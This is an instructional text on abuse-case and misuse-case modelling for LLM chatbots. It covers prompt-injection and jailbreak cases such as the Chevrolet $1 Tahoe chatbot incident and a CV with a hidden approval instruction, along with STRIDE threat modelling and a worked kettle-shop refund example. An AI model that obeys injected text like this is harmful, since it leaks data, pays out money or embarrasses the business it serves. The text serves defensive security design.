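# Abuse-case modelling for chatbots and inference engines

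## Chatbots, inference engines and jailbreaks

Abuse-case modelling is a way to work out, before a product ships, how somebody could use it to do harm. Each abuse case describes a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that results in harm. The technique dates from 1999 and was first used on ordinary software. Engineers now apply it to products that contain a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Attackers can often exploit these products using only plain language.

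An early public example involved Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership that in December 2023 had a chatbot on its website, built by the software company Fullpath on OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to *Incident 622*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, a visitor named Chris Bakke told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to describe its answers as binding. Bakke then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot replied, "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer". A press report in the database put the price of a fully loaded Tahoe at more than $76,000 and said the dealership did not honour the deal. Landymore, in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1*, described several users getting similar offers, and another report in the database described a user asking the chatbot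 for Python code before the dealership switched it off. General Motors pointed out that dealers had chosen the tool themselves.

Nobody lost a car in the incident, and it is not obvious how to classify the failure. The database's automatic classifier filed it under "lack of capability or robustness" and marked the outcome as unintentional, although the same scheme has a category for malicious actors and misuse, and Bakke's instructions were deliberate. A team that accepts the classifier's label will look for a better model, while a team that treats the incident as misuse will ask what a visitor to the site can make the chatbot do, which is the starting question of abuse-case modelling.

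### One message through the feature

The Watsonville chatbot was an embedded LLM feature, which is a product function that passes input to a large language model and uses its output. The model is only one part of such a feature. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) review 198 works on attacks and defences. They list user interfaces, databases, programming interfaces and modules for processing input and output as possible components of an LLM system, and say a security assessment should cover the weaknesses of all of them.

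Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support chat that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message first goes to the shop's server, which runs ordinary code and can check whether the customer is logged in. The server may send the text to an input filter, often a smaller model that classifies messages as acceptable or suspect. If the message passes, the server starts to assemble everything the main model will need.

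The developer instructions, usually called the system prompt, come first. The shop's programmers wrote them months ago to set out what the chatbot is for, what tone it should take and what it must never promise. The earlier turns of the conversation follow. The server then adds documents it has retrieved because they seem relevant, such as the returns policy, the order record and the kettle's product page with its customer reviews. It also adds descriptions of the available tools, which are functions in the shop's own software for tasks such as finding an order or issuing a refund. The customer sees almost none of this. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of a risk list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), repeats OWASP's advice that designers should assume outsiders can discover all of it.

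The whole bundle goes to the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model and returns its output. (Older books on AI use the same term for the part of an expert system that applies rules.) The engine cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. It runs the model over the row of numbers and gets a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one of these tokens, adds its number to the row and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit.

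The model's output may be an answer to the customer or a request to use a tool, which is text in an agreed format that names a function and the values to give it. The model cannot issue a refund itself; the shop's code reads the request, decides whether to carry it out, and feeds the result back to the model for another run. An output filter then checks the draft reply, the customer reads it, and the server logs the exchange.

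The programmers wrote the instructions in that bundle and the customer wrote the complaint, but anyone with an account could have written the reviews on the product page.

### No boundary between instructions and data

By the time the model runs, these authors have become hard to tell apart. Write *d* for the tokens of the developer instructions, *r* for those of the retrieved documents and *u* for those of the user's text. The engine then computes

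P(next token | *d*, *r*, *u*)

over one continuous sequence. Developers do put labels between the parts to mark which is which, but the labels are themselves tokens in the sequence. Training can teach a model to give *d* more weight than *r*. Nothing in the computation guarantees that it will do so for every possible *r*.

Conventional software has had this kind of problem for decades. A website might look up a customer by inserting the name a visitor types into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then change what the command does. *StruQ* (2024), a paper on defences for language models, attributes this to mixing control and data in a single string, and finds the same flaw behind attacks on web pages and Unix command lines. Telephone networks also had this flaw until engineers moved the control signals to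 a separate channel.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database parses the command before the text arrives, so it treats the text only as a value, whatever the text contains.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. Engineers can enforce a separation between instructions and data in a database because the database already treats them differently. David C writes that inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions or mark which passages are data, but the model still has no underlying distinction between the two. These methods make a successful attack less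 likely, and David C recommends some of them for that reason, while warning readers against any product that claims to stop such attacks altogether.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions two research directions for separating commands from information more firmly. One is blocks of text that the model could use for information but never as commands. The other is separate policy software that would decide which content may authorise an action. According to the survey, today's delimiters and role labels are not a hard boundary. David C writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully cure the problem. This does not prove that a cure is impossible, but a team designing a chatbot now has to plan without one.

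It is harder to say how often the missing boundary leads to real damage. The list OWASP (2026) published in August again ranks prompt injection, which exploits this weakness, as the top risk. Practitioners' votes make up three-quarters of the ranking. The remaining quarter, as Invicti explains, comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, and prompt injection would not have made the top ten on those alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports OWASP's explanation that teams defend against it heavily, so fewer clean exploits are recorded. That may be right, but the count would look much the same if attacks were rare or if victims didn't report them, and a dealership embarrassed by its chatbot has little reason to file a vulnerability report.

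### Jailbreaks, injections and safeguards

Direct prompt injection is input typed by the user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Bakke's one-dollar Tahoe is one example. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes another, in which Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its developer instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in external material that the model reads, such as a web page or a document. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system, and the recruiter did nothing unusual.

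Neither kind requires malicious intent. OWASP (2024) describes a company that puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify applications written by AI. An applicant who does not know about the instruction asks a model to polish a CV for the job and triggers the detection.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards here include any measure against abuse, such as training the model to decline certain requests, classifiers that screen input and output, access controls on tools and records, and log monitoring. Monitoring is easy to overlook because it doesn't stop abuse by itself, but it can alert people to it. Business Insider's account of the Watsonville affair, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, begins with an automated alert reaching Fullpath's chief executive on a Sunday.

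Writers disagree about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. In OWASP's 2023 list, the *LLM01* entry gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. The next edition made it one form of prompt injection, in which the attacker gets the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. IBM treats the two as distinct techniques. David C does not discuss jailbreaks, but defines prompt injection by the act of joining a developer's instructions to untrusted content in one prompt. By that definition, a person who coaxes a model with no developer's prompt into answering a forbidden question has not performed prompt injection. Moia and colleagues observe that researchers often use the terms interchangeably.

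From here on, "injection" refers to how the text reached the model and the fact that it changed the model's behaviour, while "jailbreak" means that a safeguard failed. Many inputs are both. The hidden line in the CV is an injection, but it is a jailbreak only if the recruiter's system had some safeguard against following instructions from candidates. Likewise, Bakke's input in the Tahoe case was a jailbreak if Fullpath had built in something to stop the chatbot agreeing to sales. Otherwise, it was an injection into a system with no defence at that point.

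The distinction matters in practice even under OWASP's classification. OWASP advises that developer instructions and input handling can help against prompt injection in general, but that preventing jailbreaks requires ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A company that uses a supplier's model can change its own instructions and input handling immediately, but it depends largely on the supplier for those updates.

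### Why "must resist jailbreaks" is not a requirement

A security requirement states what a system must do or prevent when someone is trying to make it fail. Designers use it to choose a mechanism, and testers use it to check whether the mechanism works. Product teams tend to write "the chatbot must resist jailbreaks", which sounds like a requirement but helps neither group.

The sentence does not specify an attacker. In the kettle example, an anonymous visitor can do little except type into the chat window, while a reviewer can get text to the model through the product page without opening the chat. A filter on the chat window may work well against the visitor but does nothing about the reviewer, so a designer cannot judge whether the filter is enough without knowing which of them to worry about.

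It names no harm either. At Watsonville one visitor wanted Python code, which would have cost the dealership a little computing time, and another wanted a car for a dollar. In the kettle shop the model can request refunds, so there is actual money at stake. David C's rule of thumb for features with tools is that the impact of an injection is whatever could follow, at worst, from giving the attacker those tools directly. Once a team has named a harm, it can often find a safeguard that does not depend on spotting the attack. If the harm is a promise to sell below the listed price, ordinary code can compare any price in a draft reply with the stock list, however the visitor went about getting it there. (The code would have to catch prices spelled out in words, too.)

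The sentence also doesn't specify how many attempts the chatbot has to withstand, over how long, or from people of what skill. A tester who runs two hundred known jailbreaks and sees them all fail has learned only about those two hundred, and attackers can reword them in endless ways that a filter for known phrases will miss. The sentence doesn't limit refusals either. A chatbot that declined every message would resist jailbreaks perfectly, but it would also block every legitimate request, which is total over-refusal.

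If the sentence sets a limit of zero jailbreaks, by anybody, ever, it requires something that nobody knows how to build. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 advice is to design the surrounding system on the assumption that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach. A requirement that fits this advice has to cover the dollar car or the stolen refund, who might try for it, and by what means, which are the details a team records in an abuse case.

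## What an abuse case records

McDermott and Fox's 1999 paper, *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, gave developers a template for recording these details. McDermott and Fox wrote it for programmers who had to build secure software but weren't security specialists. These programmers found the specialists' mathematical models hard to follow, so McDermott and Fox adapted the use case, which the programmers already knew.

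A use case describes a type of complete interaction between a system and one or more actors, which may be people or other machines. One example is checking a balance at a cash machine, from inserting the card to taking it back, including what the machine does after three wrong PINs. An abuse case takes the same form but ends in harm to the system, one of the actors or somebody else with a stake in the system.

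Their running example is a teaching laboratory they were setting up in their department at James Madison University. Students would log in over the internet to practise attacking and defending computers, so the lab's files could be useful to a real attacker. The actors in the ordinary model are a student, an instructor and an administrator. The abuse model has a malicious student and two outsiders, the Script Kiddie and the Nazgul (a name from *The Lord of the Rings*). Its eight abuse cases include copying another student's work, tampering with scores and browsing the exercises.

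### The actor

Use cases give little detail about their actors. McDermott and Fox want an abuse case to describe each actor's resources (including time), skills and objectives, and the two outsiders in their work differ in all three.

| | Script Kiddie | Nazgul |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Works alone, with equipment an individual could buy or steal from an employer | Has an organisation's budget, equipment and technical help, and may rehearse on a copy of the system |
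| Time | About 24 hours on a particular system | Up to 90 days to prepare and carry out an attempt |
| Skills | Limited; mostly uses other people's tools | Can design operating systems, network protocols and cryptographic algorithms |
| Objectives | Vandalism, theft and showing off | Espionage, warfare or terrorism on the organisation's behalf, with no wish to show off |

McDermott and Fox offer no evidence for the 24 hours and the 90 days, which are assumptions, but the figures are useful because a team can argue from them. For instance, a 40-bit encryption key might rule out an abuse case by the Script Kiddie, who lacks the resources to break it, but not the same case by the Nazgul. McDermott and Fox call ruling out a case this way "refutation". For the same reason, their lab model lists browsing the exercises twice, once with ready-made tools and once with an attack engineered for this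 lab.

An actor is a role, so one person can fill several. Someone working as a Nazgul may first probe the lab as a Script Kiddie would. During that probing, they are modelled as having no more than a Script Kiddie's time and skill.

The kettle shop's chatbot could face similar actors. A visitor who spends an evening trying phrases from a forum resembles the Script Kiddie. If the shop built its feature on a model that anyone can download, a better-funded attacker can practise on a copy, as the Nazgul does, and the shop's logs will contain no trace of the attacker until the real attempt.

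### Privilege, paths and harm

An attacker with total control of a machine can commit any abuse on it, so designers learn very little from a case that assumes total control. McDermott and Fox start from the least privilege needed to do the harm and list the levels above it, up to the highest they intend to deal with. In the case where the Script Kiddie browses exercises, the lowest level is taking over one student's session once, and the highest is installing altered system programs with administrator rights. For a stolen refund at the kettle shop, the lowest might be an ordinary customer account and the highest an employee's right to edit the developer instructions.

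The next field describes the interaction. A use case can follow one main sequence of events because its writer knows what should happen, but someone writing an abuse case doesn't know where the flaw will be. McDermott and Fox therefore record a family of possible interactions, usually as a tree. In their example, the root is the lab, the next levels are the types of computer in the lab and the programs on each, and the leaves are the files the attacker wants. One path runs from the lab to a target computer, then to its file manager, and then to the documentation for an exercise. The tree shows four programs on that computer and two kinds of file, which makes eight paths. Each additional exploitable component adds more. The tree leaves out paths on which the attacker fails, since they do no harm.

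The last field records the harm in terms from the user's own work. For the browsing case, McDermott and Fox write that the lab's users will be legally, ethically and morally responsible for increasing the Script Kiddie's abilities, rather than writing "unauthorised read access". A head of department who doesn't know what a file permission is can still decide whether that matters and how much convenience to give up to prevent it.

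### When a leak becomes an abuse case

McDermott and Fox are strict about the word "complete". Their example is a session key, a temporary secret that protects one exchange between computers. If an interaction reveals the key to somebody who should not see it, they do not yet call it an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to expose a message or change stored data. If the interaction goes on to include posting the key on a public web page, they do. (The line is a little odd, since nobody need have read a message at that point either.)

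An abuse case has to end in harm to someone, but a jailbreak does not. Suppose a visitor gets a kettle shop's chatbot to give instructions for picking a lock, which its safeguards forbid, and the instructions are nonsense. This is a jailbreak because a safeguard has failed, but nobody is worse off. The team has to continue the story until it reaches some harm, or leave it out of the model. For example, the visitor might post a screenshot that drives customers away, which makes the story an abuse case with the shop as the victim, whether or not the instructions work. If the harm is a burglary, the instructions do have to work, and they should also give the burglar something that a web search would not.

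At the Watsonville dealership, "a visitor buys a Tahoe for a dollar" never became a complete abuse case, because the dealership kept its car, but "a visitor embarrasses the dealership" did. A team that records only the purchase will conclude that nothing went wrong.

Some replies do harm as soon as somebody reads them, such as one that gives a stranger another customer's address. Others may become harmful later. The chatbot's lock-picking instructions, useless now, could improve when the supplier updates the model. A bug that falls short of an abuse case can therefore still be worth fixing. Anthropic allows for this in its risk score for people misusing its models, which combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. McDermott and Fox's rule is better suited to deciding what to include in the abuse-case model than which bugs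 to ignore.

### Building the model

McDermott and Fox build the abuse model one step behind the use-case model, using each part of the use-case model as it becomes available. They begin with the actors. If a normal user might do harm, they add a malicious counterpart under a separate name, partly because some customers are sensitive to the suggestion that their own people might be a threat. Then they add outsiders, whom they distinguish mainly by skills and resources. Next they work out how each actor interacts with the system, name the resulting abuse cases and draw a diagram.

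Modellers write the full descriptions only once the system has enough structure for a tree. McDermott and Fox warn against writing rigorous descriptions early, because a design change can eliminate whole cases.

The first of the two remaining checks covers the number of cases and their level of detail. A model can contain too many unlikely cases, although McDermott and Fox advise caution in discarding these. It can also contain too many cases that differ only trivially, such as two password thefts that use different command shells. Jailbreaks can easily lead to this kind of duplication. If ten wordings let the same actor steal the same refund by the same route, the team probably needs one abuse case and ten tests.

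In the second check, the team confirms that each case ends in harm and includes a version using the least privilege, and that no critical abuse is missing. McDermott and Fox want users and customers involved in this check as well as at the start.

### Misuse cases

McDermott and Fox keep use cases and abuse cases on separate diagrams, while Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* (2001), put both on one diagram. They define a misuse case as a function that the system should not allow and that results in loss for the organisation or another stakeholder. They draw misuse cases in inverted colours among the ordinary use cases.

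The shared diagram makes it easier to see which normal functions an attacker relies on, and protecting those functions adds to their cost. Sindre and Opdahl imagine a feature that is useful and cheap to build but not strictly necessary. If it enables a dangerous misuse, the team has to count the cost of protection too, and may do better to drop the feature. The same calculation is worth doing for a chatbot's ability to issue refunds.

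Sindre and Opdahl originally linked the two kinds of case with arrows labelled "prevents" and "detects". Alexander (2003), in *Misuse Cases*, uses "threatens" and "mitigates", and describes the analysis as a game in which each side answers the other's best move. In his example, a thief threatens the driver's use of a car, so the designers add a lock. The thief then defeats the lock, so the designers consider a key that identifies the driver with a digital code. Røstad, in *An extended misuse case notation* (2006), reports that Sindre and Opdahl later adopted Alexander's terms, and thinks the change sensible because a countermeasure is unlikely to remove a threat entirely. Alexander had already called the goal of neutralising every threat "wishful thinking" that "cannot be stated as a requirement".

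Sindre and Opdahl's written template also has fields that McDermott and Fox's lacks. One lists the conditions that must hold for the misuse to succeed. In their example, a crook obtains the password of an online shop's operator, and one condition is that the operator can log on over the network. If the shop ends remote log-on, this misuse can no longer succeed, even if nobody spots the crook. Another field records the result the customer wants guaranteed and leaves the method to the designers. As a rough rule, Sindre and Opdahl treat the customer's wish to prevent a misuse as a requirement and the choice of method as a design decision.

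They also cover accidental misuse, which would include someone pasting a document into a chatbot without knowing it contains instructions. McDermott and Fox's template fits this case less well because its actors have harmful objectives.

The written record can also help after release. Sindre and Opdahl describe a team that chooses a weak, cheap defence because an attack seems unlikely, then finds instructions for the attack on a public website. If the team recorded the misuse case, it can raise its estimate of the risk, find the parts of the design involved and look up the stronger defences it rejected. Chatbot teams face this situation whenever someone publishes a new jailbreak.

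### Anti-goals

*Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) describes a more systematic way to find threats, which is to negate the system's own goals. The resulting anti-goals are things an attacker might want to bring about.

For a bank's website, one goal is that no unauthorised person knows both the number and the PIN of an account. In slightly simplified notation, for every person *p* and account *a*:

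¬Authorised(*p*, *a*) ⇒ ¬[Knows(*p*, number of *a*) ∧ Knows(*p*, PIN of *a*)]

The anti-goal is that at some time there is a person and an account for which this fails:

◊ ∃*p*, *a*: ¬Authorised(*p*, *a*) ∧ Knows(*p*, number of *a*) ∧ Knows(*p*, PIN of *a*)

The analyst then asks who would benefit. Van Lamsweerde's candidates are a thief, a hacker and the bank's own quality assurance team. Asking why they would want this leads to larger anti-goals, such as stealing money from accounts, which may suggest other threats. The analyst also asks how each anti-goal could be achieved, and stops on reaching things the attacker can do and the software weaknesses that make them possible.

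In the bank example, the downward questions produce two routes. A thief can start with an account number and look for the matching PIN, or start with a PIN and look for a matching account number. Banks usually block the first route by limiting PIN attempts. The second is easier for a group brainstorming attacks to miss, but the method finds it because account numbers and PINs play symmetrical parts in the formula. Van Lamsweerde says this second route corresponds to a sophisticated real attack described in earlier research.

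Van Lamsweerde had tried the method on only four cases when the paper appeared, and left open the question of when the cycle of requirement, attack and countermeasure ends. The method is also harder to apply to chatbots, because the formal derivation depends on stated rules about how the system and its surroundings behave. A team can write such rules for the code that issues refunds, but has no comparable rules for how a language model responds to an arbitrary message. The team can still use the questions about who, why and how without the formulas.

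### Workshops and orphan cases

A team can start without these notations by holding a workshop. Four hours is a reasonable amount of time to set aside at first. Someone who knows the business explains a feature, penetration testers suggest ways to abuse it, and developers discuss what might stop those abuses. The group then rates the risk of each case, decides whether to address or accept it, and records why. Each case gets an identifier that programmers and testers can include in their work, so that anyone can later find where the product deals with it.

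Developers know their system better than anyone else in the room, but they find it hard to notice their own assumptions, so whatever they say users "can't" or "won't" do is worth writing down. For the kettle shop, one such statement would be "Customers can't see the developer instructions". Another technique is to describe normal use in a sentence and insert "not" in different places. For example, "The chatbot refunds customers who returned their goods" yields refunds to people who are not customers and refunds for goods nobody returned.

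These sessions can also degenerate into listing famous attacks. In *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, Dashti and Radomirović (2018) call the results orphan misuse cases because they aren't connected to any function of the system under study. "Buffer overflow" is an orphan misuse case, as is any threat whose remedy amounts to "secure it". Dashti and Radomirović include an example from Røstad's paper among those they criticise.

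Dashti and Radomirović's example of a proper misuse case concerns a political party's website that refuses to register the same email address twice. An outsider can enter a public figure's address and learn from the error message that this person probably has an account, and so probably sympathises with the party. A general list of attacks would not include this misuse. They therefore advise teams to start with a use case and work out its misuses. They advise against starting with an adversary and brainstorming, which is close to the order McDermott and Fox recommend. Dashti and Radomirović's evidence is thin so far. They noticed that their students stopped reciting attack names once every misuse case had to include a normal function, and they left a test in industry to future work.

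By their standard, "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are too general, because they threaten almost any chatbot and reveal nothing about a particular one. "A customer obtains a refund for a kettle they kept" is specific to the shop. They leave code-level attacks out of requirements work because programmers have dedicated techniques for them, such as testing and code inspection. That reasoning transfers badly to prompt injection, which has no such remedy and so belongs in the requirements, as a path within the refund case.

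### Studies of the technique in use

The evidence on how well the method works is modest, and nearly all of it comes from ordinary software. Alexander (2002), in *Initial Industrial Experience of Misuse Cases in Trade-Off Analysis*, describes using misuse cases to weigh design options in a railway workshop. For a master's thesis, *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, Mæhre (2005) introduced misuse cases to one software team and evaluated them through workshops and interviews. The method was easy to learn and use, and the results were good for the time it took. These findings are encouraging, but they come from a single team, and Mæhre's adviser was Sindre, one of the method's inventors.

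Attack trees, a rival technique, put an attacker's aim at the top and branch downwards into ways of achieving it. In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014), practitioners tried both techniques at their own workplaces. They tended to find more threats with attack trees, as students had in two earlier experiments. Misuse cases tended to turn up threats associated with earlier stages of development, when changing a design is usually cheaper. The result does not count directly against McDermott and Fox's abuse cases, which can contain part of an attack tree. The number of threats found is also a poor measure of their quality, since a long list may contain many orphaned threats.

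Few companies seem to use abuse cases in testing. Weir, Migues and colleagues analysed 322 assessments of security practice at 211 companies over twelve years in *Infiltrating Security into Development* (2021). The assessors looked for 121 activities, and the paper gives building and using abuse cases in quality assurance as its example of a rare one. Every company in the data had a dedicated software security group, so the practice is probably rarer elsewhere. Black Duck, which publishes the continuing survey, reports that the use of such tests more than doubled between the fourteenth and fifteenth editions, but the scorecard in its *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* still shows only six of 121 firms using them.

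McDermott and Fox deliberately left their abuse-case models ambiguous and incomplete so that customers could understand them. They concede that these qualities "render them unfit as tools for high assurance", and they would still use mathematical models of security for that purpose.

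## Deriving abuse cases from a feature's design

Threat modelling is a more methodical way to find abuses than a workshop, which finds the ones its participants happen to think of. The analyst draws how data moves through the feature, marks where trust changes, lists what is worth protecting and who might attack it, and then asks what could go wrong at each point in the drawing. Each answer is a threat, which becomes an abuse case once the team has given it an actor, a path and a harm.

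### Drawing the data flows

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people or outside systems), processes (code that handles data), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), drew one for a medical assistant based on openCHA, an open-source framework for health chatbots. A patient or doctor types a question into a web application. One process gathers patient records and outside medical knowledge, another plans the answer with the help of the language model, and the reply returns to the web application. The diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores and 33 data flows.

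The diagram for the kettle shop's support chatbot is much smaller. The external entities are the customer in the chat and the people who write reviews. The processes are the shop's server, the model, the order lookup and the refund function. The stores hold orders, reviews, the returns policy and the logs. The flows follow a message through the feature and end with arrows from the server to the customer, the order lookup and the refund function.

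Whoever draws that last arrow first has to know whether anything sits between the model's request and the refund function. In a new product, people may disagree about this.

### Where trust changes

Nagaraja and Bahsi marked eight trust boundaries on their diagram, around areas such as the patient database, the outside knowledge sources and the model. They treat every flow that crosses a boundary as suspect, and generally leave out interactions between components inside the same boundary because those components trust each other. Leaving these out saves a lot of work on a diagram with 33 flows, but it depends on the boundaries being in the right places.

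For a language-model feature, it is safer to draw the trust boundary by who could have written the text than by who owns the system that stores it. The kettle shop keeps its product reviews in its own database, but strangers wrote them, so they belong outside the boundary. The same applies to any part of an order record that a customer typed, such as a delivery note. An analyst who draws the boundary by ownership will put the reviews on the trusted side and never examine the flow from them to the model.

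The model's output needs the same suspicion. Nagaraja and Bahsi give the model its own boundary and treat what crosses it as untrusted. Elsewhere they leave overreliance on the model out of scope and assume that its outputs are trustworthy, which is hard to reconcile with that boundary. In the kettle shop, much of the analysis depends on whether the refund function may act on the model's output.

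### STRIDE's six threat types

STRIDE, popularised by Microsoft, is a list of six threat types whose initials make up the name. The analyst takes an element of the diagram and considers each type in turn. The examples below are from Nagaraja and Bahsi, for the language model in their medical assistant.

| Threat type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another person or component | An attacker supplies a fake update of the model |
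| Tampering | Someone alters data or the way the system behaves | Direct or indirect prompt injection leads to unsafe medical advice |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny what they did | An attacker changes the query history to hide a malicious message |
| Information disclosure | Information reaches someone with no right to it | The model reveals a patient's data |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system | A flood of complex queries delays answers to doctors |
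| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers they should not have | Weak access controls let an attacker change the model's parameters |

Not every threat type applies to every element. In the version of the method that Nagaraja and Bahsi use, an external entity is subject to spoofing and repudiation. A data flow is subject to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A data store can be subject to repudiation as well as those three, and a process is subject to all six.

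The analyst therefore has to decide what kind of element a language model is. Nagaraja and Bahsi considered drawing it as a data store, which would have excluded spoofing and elevation of privilege from the analysis. They chose a process because the model acts on its inputs and because their imagined hospital runs its own copy. They write that if the hospital had called a supplier's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity, and the main threats would have been impersonation and poor accountability.

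Many shops rent their models. If the kettle shop draws the supplier's model as an external entity, the analyst no longer considers tampering at the model, where Nagaraja and Bahsi found indirect injection. The analyst might still find the threat on the flows into the model, but only if someone recognises that a product review can be a means of tampering. One way to avoid this problem is to draw the supplier as the external entity and keep the model as a process on the shop's diagram, since the shop decides what text the model receives and what happens to its output.

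The healthcare analysis lists direct prompt injection twice, once on the flow from the user to the web application and once at the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi think this is useful because the two places have different remedies and often different owners. Security staff can filter the incoming message, while data scientists can train the model to reject it. These teams tend to work separately, so a threat listed under only one of them may be only partly addressed.

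Moia and colleagues, who also apply STRIDE to language-model systems, often assign one threat to several of the six STRIDE types. For example, they classify an attack through a hostile web page as tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Arguing over the correct type would waste time, because the types are there to make the analyst consider threats that nobody had raised.

Moia and colleagues also show why a team should start from its own design. They score an attacker impersonating a user at 5.0 on a ten-point severity scale when the model runs on the user's device, and 6.4 when it runs on a server that anyone can reach. On the device, the attacker first needs physical access or malware.

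### Listing assets, and the Tartu model

STRIDE works through the parts of a system. An asset-oriented method starts with whatever somebody would be sorry to lose. Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, built a general model of this kind. Karagjaur reviewed 45 sources and sorted the attacks in them into 13 classes with 24 variants. The thesis links each variant to the asset it threatens, to security requirements and to countermeasures. Its business assets include training data, input data and the model's parameters. Its seven system assets are the parts that hold or handle these:

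- the input interface
- the model
- the processing system as a whole
- the hardware
- the supporting software
- the IT infrastructure
- the training system

To check the result, Karagjaur compared it with Mistral Small 3.1, a model that anyone can download. Each system asset scored 1 if Mistral's product had a matching part, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. With *s* for these scores and *n* for the number of system assets,

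completeness = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* = 6.5 / 7 ≈ 0.93

The missing half-point was for the training system, because Mistral documents how to adapt the model but not how it was trained.

"Completeness" overstates what the score of 0.93 shows. Six of the seven assets Karagjaur expected to find were present, and one was partly present. The score does not measure how many possible attacks the threat model covers. Some of the assets, such as an input interface and hardware, are found in almost any language model. Karagjaur also scored the processing system separately from the hardware, software and infrastructure that make it up, so much of the same evidence counts more than once. If the kettle shop's chatbot has a refund function that matches none of the seven assets, its score does not fall. Karagjaur did the scoring alone and names this as a possible source of bias.

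The thesis also shows the risk of ruling out a threat too early. Karagjaur marked jailbreaks, one of the 24 variants, as less applicable to Mistral Small because Mistral offers an official guardrail, an extra instruction that suggests safer behaviour. When he tested 73 usable jailbreak prompts from a public collection, 57 produced harmful output without the guardrail and 51 with it. The thesis treats threats against the training system as inapplicable because the match was only partial, though Mistral must have used some system to train the model.

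For the kettle shop, a short list of assets in the business's own words is more useful than a general one. The chatbot can affect the shop's money, its customers' order records and its reputation. Reputation is not among Karagjaur's system assets, and it is easy to leave out because it doesn't appear in any box on the diagram.

### Describing the actors

*Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) includes a template that connects the attacker to the parts of the design. Its example is a chatbot at an imaginary university, which answers questions about courses and can draw on confidential records for staff. For prompt injection, the attacker is a logged-in student or someone who has got past the login. The attacker can program and may be trying the attack as an experiment. The template then lists what the attack depends on: an input filter that recognises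 past attacks but misses variations, a weak password policy, the model's tendency to be helpful, and logs that nobody reviews.

That list of components is a worthwhile addition to McDermott and Fox's fields because it shows which parts of the design would have to change to stop the abuse. Pankajakshan and colleagues then score the case with OWASP's risk-rating method. They rate eight likelihood factors, such as the attacker's skill and the ease of discovery, from 0 to 9. The average is 6.75, which counts as high. Impact is 4.5, which is medium, and the overall risk is high.

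The scores depend on accurate descriptions of the harm. The written analysis of this case describes the loss of confidentiality as "minimal non-sensitive data disclosed", but the scoring sheet describes it as "extensive critical data disclosed". The discrepancy happens not to affect the result, because no score for that one factor would move the impact out of OWASP's medium band. But a reader who saw only the final rating could not tell that the team had described two different harms.

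### Three cases for the kettle shop

Once the team has drawn the diagram and listed the assets and actors, it can derive its abuse cases. The table uses McDermott and Fox's fields and adds the components each case depends on.

| | A: Refund outside policy | B: Another customer's order | C: Abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A customer with a spare evening and no technical skill, who wants money | A reviewer who suspects that the chatbot reads reviews, and wants personal data or mischief | A visitor who wants to embarrass the shop or insult somebody |
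| Least privilege | An ordinary customer account | An account that can post reviews | None, if the chat opens before login |
| Path in outline | Chat message, model, refund request, refund function | Review, model, order lookup, reply | Chat message, model, reply, publication |
| Depends on | A refund function that accepts the model's decision | Review text that the model can follow as an instruction, and a lookup that will return other people's orders | A model and an output filter that let the message through |
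| Harm | The shop pays money it does not owe | A stranger learns a customer's address and purchases | The target is insulted and the shop's name is attached to it |

Case A comes from the flow between the model and the refund function. Elevation of privilege is the useful STRIDE type here, because a customer cannot grant a refund on a kettle they kept, but the chatbot can, and a customer who persuades it to do so is using its privilege. Nagaraja and Bahsi's analysis would more likely classify the same event as tampering, recorded at the customer's incoming message. Both are defensible, but recording it at the refund function has the advantage that the money leaves there, whatever the customer typed.

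The actor in case A may be honest. Many people will argue with a shop about a rule they think is unfair, and some will be right. The case therefore has to be defined against a definite policy. If that policy gives human staff discretion over late returns, the team has to decide how much of that discretion the chatbot has before anyone can tell abuse from good service.

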